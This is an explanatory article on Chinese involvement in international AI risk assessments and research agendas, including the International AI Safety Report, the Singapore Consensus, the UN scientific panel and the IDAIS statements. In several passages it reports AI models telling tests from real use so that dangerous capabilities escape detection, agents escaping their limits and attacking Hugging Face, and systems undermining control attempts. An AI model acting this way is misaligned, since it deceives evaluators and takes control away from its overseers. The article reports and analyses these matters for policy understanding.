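# Chinese Participation in Shared Scientific Assessments and Research Agendas on AI Risk

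## Background: the assessments, the agendas and who makes them

Chinese scientists contribute to several international documents about the risks of artificial intelligence. They advise on the International AI Safety Report (hereafter the Report), a review of research that the British government commissioned and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. They helped draw up both versions of the Singapore Consensus, a list of technical problems that came out of meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026. Chinese members also sit on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. None of these documents has legal force. They attract attention because China and the United States build most of the leading AI models, compete hard over them, and have few other places where their experts work together to describe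 the dangers.

### Assessments, agendas and agreements

In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research, without running new experiments, and tell governments what is known, disputed and unknown. The best-known example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, names the IPCC as the Report's inspiration. Governments must agree on each sentence of an IPCC summary for policymakers, whereas the Report's writers have the final say over their text. The British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) asks the writers to work towards consensus and to explain where and why experts disagree, and it allows them to note dissenting views.

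A research agenda is an ordered or grouped list of technical problems that its authors think should be worked on, whereas an assessment reviews existing work. Casper and Mindermann (2026) present *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a complement to the Report and state that it is "not a policy document".

The same problem can appear in both an assessment and a research agenda. In the 2026 edition of the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Casper and Mindermann list the same difficulty as a problem for researchers to work on, since they need tests that remain accurate when a model recognises them. Neither text commits anyone to action. That would take a policy agreement, in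 which governments might, for example, undertake to require such tests before a company may release a model.

Agreements between governments on AI are limited. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82*. Neither country mentioned American export controls on AI chips, one of their most contentious issues, in its announcement, and they did not agree to slow AI development.

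The distinction also affects what a signature means. Contributors to the Singapore text speak in their individual capacities. Bengio and colleagues attach a stronger disclaimer to the Report, which does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or of any government that supported it. A Chinese professor's name in either document therefore does not commit Beijing to anything, and in the Report it does not even show that the professor accepts every finding. Bengio also separates his roles as researcher and as the Report's chair. *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), from the news site Transformer, quotes him arguing that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, but notes that he said so as a researcher.

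### Why governments want an assessment

Evidence about AI tends to arrive after the decisions it should inform, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Developers release more capable models every few months, while researchers need much longer to learn how those models affect the people and institutions that use them. If a government waits for conclusive data, it may leave the public exposed, but if it acts early, it may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful.

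Early action could go wrong. A law might, for example, identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training, and from extra computing power that a model uses while it works on an answer. Such a law would therefore miss some of the models its drafters meant to cover. But delay also carries risks. In the year between the two full editions of the Report, the programming tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

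The UN Scientific Panel faced the same difficulty. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

Assessments also age quickly. The 2026 Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. By September, the UN panel was describing AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that had escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode does not by itself show that the Report was wrong, because the definition depends on whether people can regain control, but a government official relying on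 the Report that autumn would still have needed to know about it.

### Frontier AI and evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes with each major release. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming.

Chinese and Western authors define frontier AI slightly differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that brings together governments, companies and researchers, and its contributors were mostly Chinese. It includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, along with agents, groups of agents and robots that run on frontier models, and sets no threshold for size or training compute. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot or a coding agent, but it determines whether a model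 that does one specialised job extremely well counts as frontier AI.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. An evaluator might give an AI agent real software and count the security flaws it finds; Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which one agent found 77% of them. Red teaming is a related practice in which people look for ways to break or misuse a system. Results from either need careful interpretation, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Open-weight models pose an additional problem for evaluators because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A model that passed its tests with safeguards in place may later circulate with those safeguards removed.

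### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Chinese usually uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English writing on AI, "safety" mostly concerns harm that a system may cause, through malfunction or through the way people use it, while "security" mostly concerns protection against attackers or protection of the state. Anquan appears in the ordinary Chinese terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security, and readers infer the intended sense from context.

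The Chinese word anquan can be translated as "safety" or "security", and either choice can mislead. If a Chinese official speaks of AI anquan and the translator writes "AI safety", an English reader may assume that the official is worried about loss of control, when the official meant hackers or forbidden speech. If the translator writes "AI security", the reader may miss a concern that both sides share. Under Chinese technical requirements for generative AI services, content that violates "core socialist values" also counts as an anquan risk, so an "anquan evaluation" of a chatbot can include a test for political content that few Western researchers would call a safety test.

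Translation from English into Chinese can also lose the distinction between safety and security. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the most direct Chinese translation of both names is the same. Writers can avoid the ambiguity by naming both concepts, as in the phrase "safety and security risks" in the World Internet Conference's English text. Many documents do not make the meaning clear, so a shared phrase in two languages is weak evidence of a shared concern until the reader knows which risks each side includes under it.

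### How the documents came about

China and the United States both attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI that the governments issued on the opening day. At the summit, the British government announced that Bengio would chair an assessment of the science, and an interim version appeared in May 2024.

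The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before another summit, in Paris. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding a shorter "Key Update" because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) reproduces that autumn's other update, which is dated 25 November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

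The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) puts the number of experts at over 100. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations commented on drafts. The edition lists China, but not the United States, among the nominating countries. No further edition or Key Update appears to have followed by early December 2026.

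Singapore's government began its own series in the meantime. On 26 April 2025 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published on 8 May, introduced the resulting agenda as a "living document" open to further comment. An article on the OECD's AI website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, counts 11 countries among the participants. A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the revised agenda of July 2026 has contributors from 13 countries.

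The UN track started later, in 2024, when member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025. Its members took up their appointments in 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. They published their first thematic report, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September, according to *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

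China also convenes shared assessments. The World Internet Conference published a report on AI safety and governance in November 2025 and another in November 2026. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led both.

### The Chinese institutions

Most of the Chinese names in these documents belong to a small number of institutions, and they stand at different distances from the state.

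The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national research academy, with institutes across the natural sciences and engineering. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives it as Zeng Yi's affiliation. A year later, the conference listed him under Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is one of China's leading universities in computer science and public policy. Two of its professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are senior advisers to the Report and members of the Singapore steering committee. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that develops large models and studies their risks.

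Two bodies are closer to regulation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, helps write standards and tests industry products. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, contributed to China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The September 2025 version (Framework 2.0) is official guidance, not law.

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and on exchange between Chinese and foreign experts. Its staff appear among the writers more often than their number would suggest. Kwan Yee Ng belongs to the Report's writing group and helped coordinate the writing of the 2026 Singapore text, and her colleague Oskar Galeev was a lead writer of that text. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, is a network of Chinese institutions that represents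 China in exchanges with other countries' AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models. Britain and the United States set up the first of these institutes in 2023.

### Three views of the participation

Observers draw three conclusions from this. Some hold that Chinese and Western scientists already agree on the essentials and that politics lags behind the science. Others hold that the agreement is confined to a small circle of people who know one another and represent few others. The Chinese government's position is that an assessment for the whole world belongs at the United Nations, where every state has a seat. These views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: what Chinese contributors do when they take part, whether the two sides rank the problems alike and read the same evidence the same way, whether the shared wording hides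 disagreement, and whether any of this changes what governments do. There is no single Western position in these disputes, since the United States government has kept its distance from both the 2026 Report and the UN panel while many American scientists contribute to the shared work.

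## The view that scientists already agree on the essentials

People who hold this view say that leading Chinese and Western researchers agree on a few basic points, though not on everything: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, no one yet knows how to prevent that reliably, and researchers should work across borders to find out how. Bengio is the view's best-known Western advocate. In China, it has been repeatedly endorsed by Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Concordia AI and the officials who hosted the Singapore meetings start from much the same premise.

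Proponents of this view argue that AI risks cross borders, so no country can protect itself alone. They add that rivals can share much of the research that would reduce those risks without giving up much, and that leading scientists from both sides have signed the same statements several times. They conclude that a common body of evidence can come before political trust and may help to build it.

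### The argument from mutual interest

A model built in one country can harm people in another, so each government has a stake in how carefully the other's companies work. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists models that, in the summer of 2026, broke out of their training or acted beyond the limits of their tests. Most came from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but one was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

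Bengio bases his appeal to national interest on reciprocity. "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa," he told Transformer in February 2026, citing the management of nuclear risks as a precedent. He added that he grows more optimistic about cooperation as evidence of the risks accumulates. On this account, governments that doubt the danger see no reason to restrain themselves, but better evidence from scientific assessments could change how they see their own interests.

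The Cold War offers some support for this view. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares today's meetings of AI scientists with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West from 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties.

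These cases show that enemies can cooperate on safety, but a shared interest does not guarantee that either side will keep an agreement. A government may fear an uncontrolled race and still join it if it expects the other side to cheat. Sharing the design of a weapons lock did not raise this problem, because the United States gained from safer Soviet weapons whether or not Moscow gave anything in return. Limits on AI development would raise it, so they would need a way to check compliance.

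*Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the Singapore Consensus more modestly, as "a common language for international collaboration". It also reports a red-teaming exercise on regional languages and values that involved experts from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Such work can go ahead even if the United States and China do not trust each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise argues that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems, though they take different forms in each.

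### What scientists on both sides have signed

In May 2024 *Science* published an article by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, four of them at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a scholar of politics. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned that companies were building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that people might irreversibly lose control of them. It cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

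The paper divides the open research problems into two groups. The first group needs breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI: how to supervise systems that exploit weaknesses in their tests, how to keep them predictable in new situations, and how to understand their inner workings. Progress on the second group would help governments manage systems that remain imperfect. This group includes better tests for dangerous capabilities, because existing tests can sometimes demonstrate such a capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that doesn't show a capability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further refinement.

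They called the article a "consensus paper" but acknowledged "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. These statements are compatible because people can agree that a problem is serious and unsolved while disagreeing about its causes. A research agenda needs little more agreement than that, but a regulation does because its drafters have to choose a remedy.

Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have met five times and signed a statement at each meeting. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, contains the statement from that meeting and lists 19 signatories, including the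 four founders and Zeng Yi. They called AI safety "a global public good", meaning that everyone benefits regardless of who pays, and wanted advances in safety "shared widely". The Chinese version uses "common interest" instead of "global public good", which is closer to Bengio's argument. The signatories also said that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades.

In Beijing, in March 2024, the group proposed five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

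- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists senior figures from two Chinese companies among the participants, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended and signed, found "remarkable agreement" there, according to Silicon UK.

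The Venice statement of September 2024 addressed cheating by calling for funding for research on verification methods. Its signatories included Yao, Xue, Bengio and a researcher from the American developer Anthropic. The methods would first let a government check a developer's test results. Later, according to the text Gardels reproduces, they might let one state check another's claims about safety or large training runs without exposing private information.

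The Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements and the *Science* article all set the target for safety spending at about a third of AI research and development. Not everyone agrees with that figure. One speaker at a forum that Concordia AI held during China's World AI Conference suggested 10%.

At Ditchley, the group had warned that future AI might escape human control. When it met in Shanghai in July 2025, its members stated that some current systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and they presented case studies. The signatories listed by IDAIS include Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse and two staff members of the government institute CAICT. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, calls the result the "Shanghai Consensus" and highlights its support for red lines and for research on systems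 that are safe by design.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders among the signatories. In the full text, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published in both languages, the signatories judge that frontier AI can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They predict that groups with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also report that on biology tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, AI systems went from well below the level of experts with doctorates to above it in two years. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination.

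Yao, Zeng and Tse also joined Western biosecurity specialists in signing the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* (2025) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. The statement warns that AI could help malicious actors design and build dangerous biological agents.

These five statements are good evidence that the people who signed them agree. The statements have also become more specific, and the London prediction gives a date, so it can be proved wrong. But the groups of signatories overlap, so the statements are not independent confirmations, and critics question whom the signatories represent.

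Scientists from rival countries can also agree about criminals and terrorists more easily than about each other's governments, and the London text concerns attacks by "non-state actors". Two months earlier, Bengio had pointed Transformer to a case in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool in cyberattacks. The English version of the London text puts the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error, since the rest of the two versions corresponds closely.

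### Which research rivals can afford to share

Signatures do not show that cooperation would be safe, a question Bucknall and colleagues examined for four areas of technical work. They asked whether joint research in each area could advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm. They rated the areas as follows.

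| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

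Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They do best because their drafters write down what all parties already know. The authors also count reviews of existing research as protocols, including the interim edition of the Report. They warn that states may skew a standard or a review towards their own interests.

Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The parties can agree in advance which facts to check, which limits what they learn about each other. The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still learn about its hardware and security, and a state that helps build a verification tool may hide a flaw in it that lets that state fake compliance.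 Developing the tools openly and rewarding outsiders who find such flaws would reduce the second risk.

Sharing infrastructure is harder because it has many uses. A computing cluster bought for safety experiments can also train dangerous systems. Working together on evaluations is also difficult when they concern weapons or hacking. For example, people who design a serious test of a model's knowledge of pathogens need much of that knowledge.

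Chinese and American researchers already work together a good deal. According to the paper, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although Americans write most of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors.

The analysis has 22 authors, including Bengio and two staff members of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the Dialogues, but none is at a Chinese institution, so it gives no Chinese judgement of what China could safely share. It also assesses only risks, leaving the benefits for later work. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, so the safest cooperation may be some of the least useful scientifically.

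### When safety research also helps the rival

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that sharing safety research carries little risk. Bucknall and colleagues themselves give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the highly rated ones. Researchers use it to make models safer, but it also improves their performance. Evaluation methods can improve performance too, because testers look for ways to get the best results a model can produce. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models.

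Bucknall and colleagues also did not rate much of the research that the *Science* paper describes as most urgent, including work on making models predictable in new situations and on understanding their inner workings. Success in either could be valuable well beyond safety, since a system that behaves reliably in unfamiliar conditions makes a better product and possibly a better weapon.

Proponents reply that scientists can choose what to share. Two countries might use the same testing software while each keeps its most dangerous test questions to itself, or test jointly for bias and falsehood but not for hacking. The London signatories similarly ask the leading AI countries to build domestic capacity to test for cyber and biological dangers, and to exchange information about threats. They also want biological defence research organised so that it does not advance offensive capabilities.

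This reply works well for shared assessments and research agendas, which draw mainly on published work that a rival can read anyway. It works less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the difficulty has grown since Bucknall and colleagues wrote. If a model can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, a joint test of its hacking ability could reveal those flaws to both governments.

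Proponents have to rely on mutual interest to justify sharing the methods that keep a model under control. If the escape of a Chinese or American system would endanger everyone, each country may want the other to have the best available controls, even if this narrows its own lead. Permissive action links are the obvious precedent, but they did not make Soviet warheads more powerful, whereas training on human feedback has made AI models both safer and more capable.

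## The view that a small group agrees and speaks for few

Sceptics accept that the signatures are genuine but argue that the same few internationally connected people keep signing these texts, that organisers invite them because they already worry about catastrophe, and that neither Chinese companies nor the Chinese state has to act on the result. If so, the statements show that a group of acquaintances agrees but little about Chinese science as a whole.

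In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville calls the apparent agreement an "imagined convergence" and argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI place "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists". Chan (2026) looks beyond the small group in *China is scared of AI*, writing that fear of AI as an existential threat is "not central to Chinese AI policymaking, nor a part of Chinese tech culture".

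Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from researchers who sympathise with the group. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest credit the China AI Safety and Development Association to an "internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs", meaning people who promote an idea until officials adopt it. They trace the concern about AI risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. In mid-2025 it did not appear to be set up to test models itself, and it imposed no binding requirements on Chinese developers.

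Singer and his co-authors think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions, but they also believe the experts' concern is genuine. They describe Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. A small group can have considerable influence on policy even if its views are a poor guide to what other scientists believe.

### Who appears in which document

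The overlap is easy to check for 2026. The table uses the lists of names in Bengio and colleagues, in Casper and Mindermann, and in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*.

| Name | 2026 Report | Singapore 2026 | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | Steering committee | – |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior adviser | Steering committee | – |
| Kwan Yee Ng (Concordia AI) | Writing group | Writing coordinator | – |
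| Xue Lan | – | Steering committee | – |
| Zhou Bowen (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | – | Steering committee | – |
| Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | – | Steering committee | – |
| Song Haitao | – | – | Member |
| Wang Jian | – | – | Member |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Steering committee | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Steering committee | – |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Lead writer | – |
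| Sören Mindermann | Adviser to the chair | Lead writer | – |

The Report names 60 people as chair, writers or advisers, not counting its reviewers, secretariat and Expert Advisory Panel. Three of the 60 work at Chinese institutions, and all three also worked on the Singapore text, compared with only seven of the other 57. The sceptics are therefore right about the overlap between these two documents. A second signature from Yao or Zhang adds almost no evidence about Chinese scientific opinion beyond the first.

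It is harder to establish whether organisers chose people for their views. They clearly did not insist on agreement among Western participants. Thomas Dietterich, a senior adviser to the 2026 Report, declined to answer a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. None of the three Chinese contributors is a comparable dissenter. Yao and Zhang helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Ng works for an organisation devoted to AI safety.

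The UN chose its panel differently, with three UN bodies reviewing more than 2,600 candidates before the Secretary-General recommended the 40 members. The two Chinese members, Song and Wang, are on neither of the other two lists. Their judgement would therefore be more independent evidence than another statement from the founders of the Dialogues, although two people are a very small sample.

### Chinese critics of catastrophe talk

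Much Chinese scepticism is about timing. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human–computer interaction at Tsinghua, told the New York Times that people in the industry often ignore talk of catastrophe. He said they see AI as at a very early stage and care most about capabilities and innovation. His remarks appear in Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes a similar attitude among some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories, who say their models still trail American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster.

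Chan adds that Chinese companies have less computing power and so expect rapid AI self-improvement to be far off. If these explanations are right, part of the disagreement is about timing and should shrink as Chinese models catch up.

Other critics trust the state to contain a rogue AI system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which carried the New York Times report, describes a possible response: "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and detain those responsible. The government's lockdowns of entire cities during the pandemic give some grounds for that confidence, but these measures work best on a system inside China whose location the authorities know. They would do much less against a model running abroad or copies of an open-weight model on thousands of private machines.

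A more political objection is that the warnings serve American interests. Chinese media have called them "fear marketing" by companies that want to keep their lead (NDTV, *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*), and the Foreign Ministry has complained of "fearmongering" (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). *AI's greatest risk* (Inquirer, 2025), a commentary from Beijing, argues that the apparent consensus at international conferences "masks a profound paradox", because each power describes the risks in terms that suit it. It says that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents the country's technology giants as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control", and it applies the same reasoning to Europe's language of ethics and China's language of a global public good.

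This may explain why an American company would exaggerate, but it is a poor explanation for Yao and Zhang's similar warnings, since neither has any obvious interest in an American lead.

Some critics think the danger is misconceived. A commentary in China Daily (2026) accuses "AI doomers" of attributing malice to systems that only do what people programmed them to do, and contrasts "realistic risks" with "exaggerated fears". That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads hatred into a chatbot's reply. But developers train these models rather than specifying their behaviour line by line, so a model can cause harm without malice and without anyone intending it.

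Chinese scientists who argue the sceptical case at length under their own names are hard to find. Most of the arguments for it come from commentators and unnamed engineers. Few scientists may hold the view strongly, or those who do may see no reason to write about a danger they consider remote.

Some Chinese scientists also hold mixed views on AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, includes Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China. In 2022 he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, but that same year he said people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, meaning that the networks are unreliable and hard to steer. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain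 as early as 2015. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but later said it was better to speed up defences than to slow development.

Neither man is among the named contributors to the 2026 Report or the 2026 Singapore text, so concern extends at least somewhat beyond those lists. However, Huang is not an outsider, because his academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association. The essay also considers whether such statements are a performance for foreigners. That is unlikely, because most of its sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The author does think some experts may speak up largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted scientists.

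### What surveys show

There is little systematic evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think about catastrophic risk. The closest is a survey of students. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The Effective Altruism Forum version adds that 85% wanted the government to regulate AI and that the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors said that other polls had also found less concern in China than in the West, but acknowledged that there was far less data from China.

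These results partly support the sceptics. Students at the two universities that train much of China's scientific elite did not share the signatories' sense of urgency. But students are not researchers, and someone can rank AI below every other threat and still think it dangerous. The survey also came two years before the escapes and attacks of 2026.

A 2023 worldwide survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an outcome like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The figure comes from thousands of people and held up fairly well across different wordings, although one of the four versions of the question produced 10%. But Dietterich's complaint about the questions applies to it, and a worldwide median cannot show whether researchers in China differ from the rest.

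Studies of publications and public statements fill part of the gap. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) attributes existential concern to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding half-year and found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them. This community is larger than the table of names suggests, but it is still a small part of a very large field. The estimate in the *Science* article indicates that safety is a minority interest elsewhere too.

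### What companies have signed and done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of "a surprising consensus" with developers abroad. Colville thinks Singer misread it. Ten of the 17 companies also contributed to safety standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

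Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two returned only assurances about the government's care for ethnic cultures. The third named some programmes but also praised official policy. He concludes that for these companies "safety" means political security first. His test shows that the chatbots censor, but a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about biological weapons or loss of control. The test works better as an argument against treating the pledge as proof of shared priorities.

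Companies' reporting on their own tests is more informative. According to NDTV, Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. NDTV adds that Chinese law does not require tests of whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them.

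Thorbecke also describes a change among Chinese AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot cut back the hacking ability of a new model, and Zhipu reviewed the security of another before releasing its weights in stages. No one from these four companies is on the 2026 Singapore list. These steps are probably the best evidence against the sceptics, because the companies bore the cost themselves. But the American incidents and the prospect of new Chinese legislation are at least as likely as the scientists' statements to have persuaded the companies.

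Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics offers another reason why Chinese companies might stay out of joint documents without dismissing the danger. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on the safety work American laboratories do first. He calls himself an outlier for believing that they take human-level AI more seriously than most observers think.

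### Does the group need to be representative?

Defenders of the shared documents point out that Western participation is also concentrated. Bengio, the only person on all three lists, has a leading role in all three bodies. Two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Report. Casper and Mindermann, who worked on the Report, are two of the three lead writers of the Singapore text. Some people who study the network also belong to it. Singer is in the Report's writing group, and his co-author Karson Elmgren contributed to the Singapore text.

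This shows that China is not alone in sending the same few people, but the sceptics' main complaint remains, because two small groups that know each other can agree without speaking for anyone else. The Chinese side also relies more on the shared people. Without those it shares with Singapore, the Report would still have 50 named writers and advisers, but none at a Chinese institution.

The Singapore text of 2026 is better evidence against this view, because it drew on a wider range of Chinese institutions. Its contributors include staff of the government institute CAICT and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers to anything, but companies and state institutes seldom send staff to meetings they see no value in. Chinese participation still has large gaps. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which Chan names as having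 models nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, are missing from the Singapore list, and none of the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 Report is Chinese.

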